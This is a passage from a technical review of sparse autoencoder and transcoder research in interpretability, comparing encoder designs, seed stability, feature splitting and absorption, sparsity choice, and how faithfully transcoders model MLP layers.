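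### Clusters with known answers

To test separability, they generated six round clusters in a plane, each with a million points. The centres were 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. They trained SAEs of all four designs, each with 128 latents, and scored individual latents by F1. This score combines precision (the share of the points activating a latent that belong to the cluster) with recall (the share of the cluster's points that activate the latent), and it equals 1 when the latent is active on every point in the cluster and no others.

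In this layout, no half-plane can isolate an inner cluster. Each inner centre is a weighted average of the three outer centres, with weights 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. If all three outer centres lie on one side of a line, so does this average, so any half-plane that contains an inner centre also contains at least one outer centre. With clusters this compact, the best half-plane covers the inner cluster and one outer cluster, giving a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

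ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. A latent that covered the inner cluster and two others would score 0.5. Their complete codes for three of the six clusters were also so similar that an automatic grouping merged them. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, though its codes split one cluster into two groups. All the designs ended training with similar reconstruction errors, so the usual plot would have shown little of these differences.

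The theory predicted TopK's results less well, because a receptive field's shape only limits what a latent can represent, and training determines what it learns within those limits. All six clusters lie in different directions, so a TopK latent could in principle isolate any of them, yet TopK did rather poorly on both test clusters. Hindupur and colleagues found that it had used two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. This was possible because they allowed at least four active latents per point in a two-dimensional space.

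Their plain-language account, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), overstates the result by claiming that a latent will never activate for a concept that violates the design's assumptions. The ReLU latents did activate on the inner cluster, but they also activated on points outside it.

The other synthetic test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with roughly equal total variance but spread along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For example, the 6-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and passed 80% on nearly all of them. With one choice of settings, SpaDE's number of active latents almost matched each cluster's dimension.

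TopK has difficulty with high-dimensional clusters because k limits how much of their variance it can explain. If a cluster spreads equally in d dimensions, k fixed perpendicular directions capture a fraction k/d of its variance. An SAE can do somewhat better by choosing different latents for each point, but a small k still leaves most of the variance unexplained when d is large. Hindupur and colleagues tried only powers of two for k, and every dimension they tested is two less than a power of two. By this calculation, the largest k below each dimension would explain only 51–67% of the variance, and the next k they tried exceeds the dimension. The test therefore cannot show whether TopK needs the full dimension or only about 80% of it.

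### A grammar model and an image model

Hindupur and colleagues next trained two-layer transformers on the artificial English grammar that Menon and colleagues had used, and fitted SAEs with 256 latents to the activations. Parts of speech formed visible clusters that occupied different numbers of dimensions. SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech with an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied between parts of speech. TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well. The comparison favoured the other SAEs, because the researchers searched for their best settings but kept the SpaDE settings they had chosen on the synthetic clusters.

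The image experiments used DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and about 1,500 pictures from each of ten classes. Each picture gives 261 activations, most of them for small patches. With 200 latents per SAE, SpaDE had the highest F1 scores across the classes, and a perfect score on a few, including tench (a fish) and French horn.

SpaDE also produced latents for parts of things, such as fins, hands and windows, which would score badly on the same measure. A fin latent that was active on a tenth of the tench activations and nowhere else would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, giving it an F1 of 0.18. Latents score best on this measure when they divide the data as finely or coarsely as the labels Hindupur and colleagues chose.

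### What an SAE assumes about neighbouring tokens

All these designs encode one activation at a time, without regard to the text around it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what this implies by treating SAE training as a problem of Bayesian inference. Minimising the squared error plus a sparsity penalty R is then equivalent to finding the most probable codes under some prior belief about them. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

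P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Under this prior, the codes at different positions are independent and have the same distribution, so the number of active latents should be distributed the same way at the start of a text as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations from two pretrained language models rose steadily with position in the text. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in. It stayed almost flat in artificial data that the researchers had built to have constant statistics over time. In the language models, correlations between tokens also changed with position. When the researchers projected an activation onto the space spanned by the preceding 500 activations, this context explained up to 80% of its variance.

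These measurements show that activations contain structure that an SAE's objective ignores, but not that the codes must lose that structure. A prior discourages some codes without forbidding them, and correlated activations will usually produce correlated codes. ICA also ignores token order, yet its "financial" component stayed active across a whole span in the sentence about the bank, so ignoring order cannot by itself explain why SAE latents are so local.

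Lubana and colleagues give a more specific mechanism based on the sparsity limit. Suppose activations near some point vary in m directions, but an SAE can use only K latents per activation, with K no greater than m. To keep the error low, the SAE must switch to different latents for some neighbouring activations. If m grows as a text goes on, a fixed K becomes more restrictive, and activations that are close together in the model can get codes with few latents in common.

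### Separating context from novelty

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part related to the context and a remainder:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

An attention layer computes p_t, the predictable code, as a weighted combination of information from earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes n_t, the novel code, from what is left. Only the novel code has to be sparse. The method still assumes that novel codes are independent over time, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, but it lets the total codes be correlated. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed stories, web text and program code about as well as the best standard SAE, with normalised errors of 0.139–0.152 for both.

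The predictable codes contained patterns that were weak or missing in the SAE codes:

- In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word, so that one "and" resembled another wherever it occurred.
- In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, similarities between predictable codes followed the correct reading. SAE codes followed the misleading one.
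- Lubana and colleagues divided activations into slowly and quickly changing parts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow part, and the standard SAEs 0.35–0.37. With the fast part, the scores were 0.18 and 0.54.

Some of this follows from how the method works. An average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the tokens contain, and tokens from one event are close together in the text, so smoothing alone would make their codes more alike. The current activation also helps choose the weights, so the code described as "predictable" is not predicted from the past alone.

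An intervention experiment gives better evidence. The model was given a long random walk through a small network of everyday words, and its activations came to reflect which words were connected. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the final token's representation with that of another word in the network. When they used the predictable codes to do this, the model's next-word predictions changed to fit the new word's position in the network for 4 of 9 words. The edit did not work with the novel codes or with standard SAE codes. At least in this case, the predictable codes captured something the model used.

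Other work supports the claim that the temporal structure is real. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the activity of SAE latents a few tokens back helped to reconstruct the current activation, but not when the activations were shuffled. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead divides the dictionary in two and trains the "high-level" half to have similar codes on neighbouring tokens. Because this training directly rewards stability, stable latents in that half are not evidence that the model represents stable concepts.

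The same issue arises with images. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove that shuffling an image's patches, together with their codes, leaves a standard SAE's loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered pieces of it. They added a separate code for local detail and a penalty on differences between neighbouring patches, which improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. However, they had generated that data with the spatial structure their method assumes, much as Hindupur and colleagues tested SpaDE on separate clusters. On DINOv2, the resulting latents matched labelled concepts better but reconstructed fine detail somewhat less accurately.

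The assumption of independence over time may also suit some layers better than others. In a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the novel code tended to explain most of the activation by the end of training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers may discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs could suit those layers.

### Three designs on the same tasks

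In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared three SAE designs on tasks that a language model performs. The designs were ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK, which shares its sparsity limit across a batch of inputs and trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. All three SAEs were for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and each had about 65,000 latents.

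For each task, the researchers collected the latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently active across different versions of the prompt. They then switched off all of these latents at the final token and measured accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier pattern | 5 latents, 95.7% | 5 latents, 65.1% | 4 latents, 64.3% |
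| Give the label assigned to a set of trigger words | 25 latents, 76.5% | 9 latents, 18.4% | 14 latents, 19.9% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 78 latents, 71.3% | 22 latents, 47.1% | 20 latents, 17.9% |
| Translate a word | 27 latents, 89.9% | 14 latents, 72.9% | 16 latents, 66.0% |

Switching off other sets of latents of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left average accuracy between 92.1% and 98.7%. In all twelve cases, switching off the selected set lowered accuracy more. Yet the five latents an analyst would find with the ReLU dictionary barely affect copying, while the five they would find with the TopK dictionary account for a third of the model's correct answers.

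Hoang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the raw counts, because designs differ in how often their latents are active. A rule that requires activity on 90% of examples will select more latents from a dictionary whose latents are active more often.

The designs also differ in how much the tasks appear to share. Hoang and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of latents as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The highest overlap was 0.40 for TopK, between copying and trigger words, and 0.13 for ReLU, between trigger words and invented rules. Part of this gap comes from the sizes of the sets. The TopK sets had 5 and 9 latents and shared 4. The ReLU sets had 25 and 78 and shared 12, nearly half of the smaller set. Even if the larger ReLU set had contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would have been only 0.32.

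Hoang and colleagues found that, for all three designs, removing a single latent in many contexts rarely changed the model's output in a consistent direction. Because the result held across designs, it is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one encoder, but it could still depend on their shared assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

### Whether a better match reveals what the network uses

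The evidence that different designs find different concepts suggests that one design's dictionary is not a complete list of what a network represents. It does not show that all the designs are wrong, because two dictionaries can each contain some real features and miss others. The tests by Hoang and colleagues are consistent with this, since latents from every design affected the model's answers. A design can also be the best one for a particular kind of concept, as SpaDE was for the inner clusters.

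No design has consistently performed best. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba, two of whom had worked on SpaDE, compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They tried to detect illegal moves from how far the model's representation shifted between one move and the next. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one. The raw activations scored about 0.68. The best SAE scored about 0.75. It was a Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

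Cao and colleagues also show that such rankings can mislead because the SAEs differ in more than design. With default settings, the average number of active latents ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 across designs, so differences in their results could have come from sparsity. They therefore picked versions with 184 to 260 active latents. Even among these, five SAEs were trained on raw activations and three on rescaled ones, and the designs still differed widely in how well their latents reconstructed the board.

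A high F1 on labelled classes gives even less information about what the network uses. The six clusters in the plane did not come from a network, so that test shows only that SpaDE can recover groups that are known to exist. The grammar experiment did use a network, but when Menon and colleagues forced an adjective latent up and down in a model trained on the same grammar, it had no effect. They found something similar with their arithmetic language. One latent was active exactly when the model needed one more expression to finish a sequence, yet forcing it up or down never changed how many expressions the model wrote.

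Those models still produced valid strings more than 99% of the time, so this does not show that they ignored grammar. The information may have been spread over other latents, which would explain why changing one made no difference. An F1 score also does not show whether the network depends on a latent or whether the latent only accompanies the relevant computation. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) raises the same caveat for Llama 3 8B, where groups of latents predict parts of speech but only interventions could show that the model uses them.

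*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B that matched these labels. The SAE's design clearly affected how well individual latents matched. TopK and an SAE trained on differences between pairs of activations did best overall, and SpaDE did not stand out. In every design, most latents responded to only one concept, which suggested that researchers could change one concept without disturbing the others.

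They then set the best-matching latent for each concept to five times its maximum and measured what changed near the model's output. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on unrelated ones. For Gemma, it averaged 0.25 with ReLU and 0.45 with TopK when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data. With ReLU, the side effects were about four times as large as the intended effect. Side effects were not apparent from the latents' activity, which had separated the concepts almost perfectly, though setting a latent so high may itself cause some of them.

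Not every concept that ReLU SAEs miss may reflect a defect in their design, because a ReLU neuron in the next layer also has a half-space receptive field. If no half-space isolates a concept, no single such neuron can isolate it in one step, although several together might. A SpaDE latent could therefore match the concept perfectly even if the next layer never uses it as a unit. To test whether it does, researchers would have to move activations into and out of the concept's region and check whether the network's later computation changes at the boundary.

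## The same sparse autoencoder trained with another seed, size or sparsity

Two SAE designs may disagree because they make different assumptions about the network. SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the random numbers training starts from, make the same assumptions, so any disagreement between them must have another cause. If an SAE's latents were the network's features, a new seed should give the same latents in a different order.

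### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one-to-one across the two SAEs, maximizing average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

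SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents, and those with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more seeds were compared. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but many had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, was active on single characters inside longer words. An analyst using the first seed could have reported a latent for these citations that an analyst using the second would probably have missed.

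Overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active latents, and rose when they trained for longer. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the SAEs trained from other seeds had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did.

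| SAE, 16,384 latents | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations less well than a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. More training did not remove the instability in the main TopK setting, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

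Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking on artificial data with 16 known features. The average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU. They had given the TopK SAE the correct number of latents and the correct k, which nobody knows for a language model. They also report an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and argue that high consistency is attainable. But an average of 0.80 would still leave 23% of latents without a counterpart if shared latents had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.3.

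Training SAEs from the same seed can also make them look more alike. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the DeepMind team behind the collection that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on this. The matches are therefore weak evidence that neighbouring layers share features.

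### Unstable latents in a stable region

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents mattered less to the network. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. The unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

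Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for most of the variation among another's. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 features with generic directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs could locate the plane, but their latents often pointed in different directions within it.

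Dictionaries trained with different seeds may therefore disagree in some cases because they describe the same activations differently, as D and DR do. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their experiment shows one way instability can arise, but does not show that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

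Small SAEs miss some information altogether, in addition to having coarser latents that larger SAEs split. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the small SAE already covered that information, so adding the latent duplicates it. In GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

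Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents from the smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues attribute this to training for sparsity, which also gave a + b its own latent in the two-neuron example. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, sparsity favours nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", with one active at a time, over six latents for the individual colours and shapes, with two active at a time.

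They looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. It represented 49,152 GPT-2 latents with a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

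Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. Their evidence that SAE latents are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that the latents can be divided. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and the unexplained variance may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity bias, so the parts it finds are no better justified as the network's units than the latents it divides.

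### Why absorption lowers the sparsity penalty

In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces this to pairs of features in which one implies the other, such as "the word is 'short'" and "the word starts with 'S'".

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose 20% of tokens produce p alone, 5% produce p + c, and the rest produce neither. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct all these activations exactly.

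| Dictionary | Code of p | Code of p + c | L0 | Average penalty ‖z‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure, so training favours it. Its encoder uses p − c for the first latent, which gives 1 for p and 0 for p + c. The first latent then looks like a detector for words starting with "S", but it is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove the general result without fixing the length of the columns. The penalty then falls further, to 0.25.

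"A is for Absorption" describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent detected words starting with "S" fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but stayed off for "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" latent impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Once the "starts with S" direction had been removed from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" latent was carrying the information that the word starts with "S".

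Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. It is harder to notice than splitting. An analyst who looks only at the examples that most strongly activate the "S" latent will miss the exceptions, because the latent does not activate on them.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, since allowing more active latents reduces absorption but also lowers agreement between seeds. Absorption could be perfectly reproducible. SAEs trained with different seeds share the same training objective, which favors absorption, so they may all learn the same misleading "S" latent, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

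### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, although researchers often treat it as a free choice between a sparser code and a more accurate reconstruction. They built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature tended to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five.

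They then started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the fifth, because this made up for some of what was missing when the L0 limit kept the SAE from using a separate latent for it. When the features instead tended not to occur together, the latents took on a negative part of the fifth.

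This mixing lowers reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by error at equal sparsity would discard the correct one. Training with too high an L0 also mixed features, but left many latents intact.

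Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the decoder columns are closest to perpendicular on average. This method found the true L0 in their artificial data. In Gemma 2 2B, it picked the L0 at which the SAEs did best on sparse probing, and it suggested that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The method could give the wrong L0 if the network's own features point in similar directions.

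Their result also complicates the search for stable latents. In the GPT-2 experiments, TopK SAEs were more reproducible with 32 active latents than with 80. If 32 is too few, the latents in the more reproducible SAEs may also be more mixed.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of features can exist even though SAEs learn different ones. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms, which are directions from a fixed list of M. The atoms must be distinct enough that the activation determines which ones are present and how strongly. Every combination of K atoms must also occur, with strengths that vary freely.

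Under these assumptions, they prove that no dictionary of any size can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents, and that a dictionary with fewer than M latents must sometimes use at least 2K active latents. The atoms are therefore the only efficient dictionary. The classic uniqueness result for sparse codes, by contrast, compares only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

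Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than a network has atoms. The recovery principle describes what such an SAE should find. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. If an SAE has m latents, the correct K and an error close to the best possible, it recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers atoms further down the list. A latent that merges "tree" and "sidewalk" is economical if the two usually appear together, but describes a tree on its own badly. The proof therefore also requires that each atom is sometimes active without each of the others.

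The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows as the square root of the dictionary size, m, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs did much better than the guarantee in simulations.

They derived three predictions and tested them with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

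The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. More common latents were more likely to persist.

It also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five selections of text, one drawn only from data sets built from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched between pairs of SAEs. For PCA, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%, so similarity between the data sets does not seem to explain the SAEs' agreement.

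The last prediction is that a sufficiently large SAE will have latents for both a general feature and its special cases, even if the general one disappeared at intermediate sizes. On average, the two largest SAEs were indeed best at recovering known categories of word beginnings, places and species. The table shows how often the Gemini latent for texts beginning with "a" was active on three of the special cases.

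| Latents | Active at once | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent lost most of these cases and later regained them, as predicted. But the largest SAE also had four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, this temporary loss disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may come mainly from too strict a sparsity limit. The example is therefore better evidence for the effect of L0 than for the effect of size.

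### Whether the two sides conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from an assumption about whether feature strengths vary. In the examples of the blue square and the word "short", every feature has a fixed strength, so the theorem about atoms, which requires varying strengths, does not apply. If blue and square can vary in strength independently, no single direction can represent every blue square, and the dictionary of nine combinations is no longer exact.

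For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues also assume that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one. The "S" latent then can't simply subtract the strength of "short", because the result would sometimes be negative. This may not prevent absorption in practice. When Chanin and colleagues slightly varied the strength of the general feature, the latent for that feature had an activity of only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and none when the general feature fell to 0.75. Their training penalized all latent activity, whereas the theory allows up to K latents and doesn't reward using fewer.

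The headline percentages also describe different groups of latents. In a dictionary with 4,096 latents, the 73% that persist are about 2,970 latents, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary. The other 97.7% could vary from seed to seed without contradicting this result. Common latents are more likely to persist across sizes and to recur across seeds, so a small dictionary will tend to look more reproducible than a large one.

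Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in how the studies match latents. Paulo and Belrose required both encoders and decoders to agree, while Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions for their main result. Gerasimov and colleagues, who also used only decoders, found that a latent in their main GPT-2 setting reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a decoder-only measure and the stricter one for the same SAEs, which lets readers compare the two directly.

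Latents with similar directions can still detect different things. A cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of a direction's squared length unaccounted for. The "a" latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents has a cosine of roughly 0.9 with the one in the largest SAE, yet it misses three quarters of the "ab" cases. When Peng and colleagues compared activity instead of direction, the share counted as persistent for Gemini fell from 73% to 60%.

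Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more and more combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to separate into atoms once both the dictionary and L0 are large enough. The existing experiments can't resolve this disagreement because they used different kinds of network. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream of language models, and Peng and colleagues studied vectors that each summarize a whole text. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

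The assumption that atoms have distinct directions may also fail in parts of a network. Twenty features in one plane violate it, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, and SAEs trained with different seeds recovered these features differently. If a network contained both well-separated atoms and crowded regions like this one, common latents would be reproducible and many others would not, which matches the results of both sets of experiments.

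Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and treat an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes the stricter check of counting how many matched pairs of latents also pass a test of their effect on the network's output. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share passed in layer 11 than in layer 6, so a match between directions was a better guide to a latent's effect in the later layer.

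## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders applied to the same layer

An SAE fit to an MLP usually reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change this was when they adopted transcoders in 2024. An SAE provides a basis for the activations, which may make the network's computation hard to follow. But if its latents are interpretable and reconstruct the activations, it correctly describes what they contain. A transcoder models a computation, and it can produce the right outputs by the wrong steps, just as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. The transcoder and the MLP may then disagree on inputs unlike those in the training data.

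*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that a basis can also mislead researchers. It distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistics, from features of the model, which its computations use. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the one direction in their activation space that gives x². An SAE or PCA fitted to the ten activations has no information about what the next layer uses, so it will probably return other directions, which describe the activations correctly but are not the one the network uses. The post lists transcoders among the methods that take more of the computation into account, but expresses doubt that any standard version handles all its counterexamples.

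Researchers also had a practical reason to model the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to describe connections between latents that hold for every input. With SAEs on both sides of an MLP, one latent's influence on another passes through the MLP's neurons and changes from input to input. An analyst may find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, without learning whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, latent i adds the following amount to the score of latent j in a later layer at the same position:

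zᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the activity of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder column and wⱼ is the encoder row of latent j. Only zᵢ depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to predict, without reading the texts that activated it, that one latent in GPT-2 Small would be active on semicolons inside bracketed citations. The texts that activated it most confirmed the prediction. However, the connections describe the MLP only to the extent that the transcoder is faithful to it.

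### What the interpretability scores measure

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on the same model and data and found the transcoder latents significantly more interpretable. They also introduced skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. These had lower error and were just as interpretable.

An earlier comparison by human raters found a smaller difference. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia 410M without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the interpretable latents, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's inputs so that both encoders would read the same activations.

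Automated scoring uses language models instead of a human judge. One model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short explanation, and a second uses the explanation to predict whether the latent is active on other texts. To test how much such explanations capture, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced the encoder of a transcoder for one MLP in Pythia 160M with Llama 3 8B, which predicted each latent's activity from its explanation and the text. Even after they corrected the overall distribution of the predictions, the modified Pythia predicted text about as badly as when they set the MLP's output to zero. Results were similar for an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer.

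The explanations correctly ruled out only about 80% of inactive cases. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time, so a 20% error rate would mean wrongly predicting that about 6,500 inactive latents were active. If the explanations also correctly identified 80% of the active latents, only about one in 250 predicted activations would be correct. Paulo and Belrose's detection score does not reveal this low proportion because it tests each explanation on equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

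A higher score therefore means that a short description better separates texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. The score doesn't measure what the latent writes to the output, or whether the MLP computes anything like it. The extra latent in Olah's toy model corresponds to nothing in the layer, but it could get a perfect score because it responds almost only to one exact input.

### A latent for something the layer never computes

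The toy layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) = |xᵢ|

In the ordinary training data, each xᵢ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Olah found that a transcoder trained on these data recovers the layer's neurons almost exactly. He then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, …). The layer did not change, so it still treated every number separately.

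A faithful transcoder needs three active latents for p, one for each 1. A single extra latent can do the same job:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), written to y₁, y₂ and y₃

On input p, this latent equals 3 − 2 = 1, so it produces the correct output (1, 1, 1). Using one latent instead of three on 5% of the inputs lowers L0, the average number of active latents, by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Olah used a sparsity penalty close to a count of active latents, and the transcoder learned a latent of this kind.

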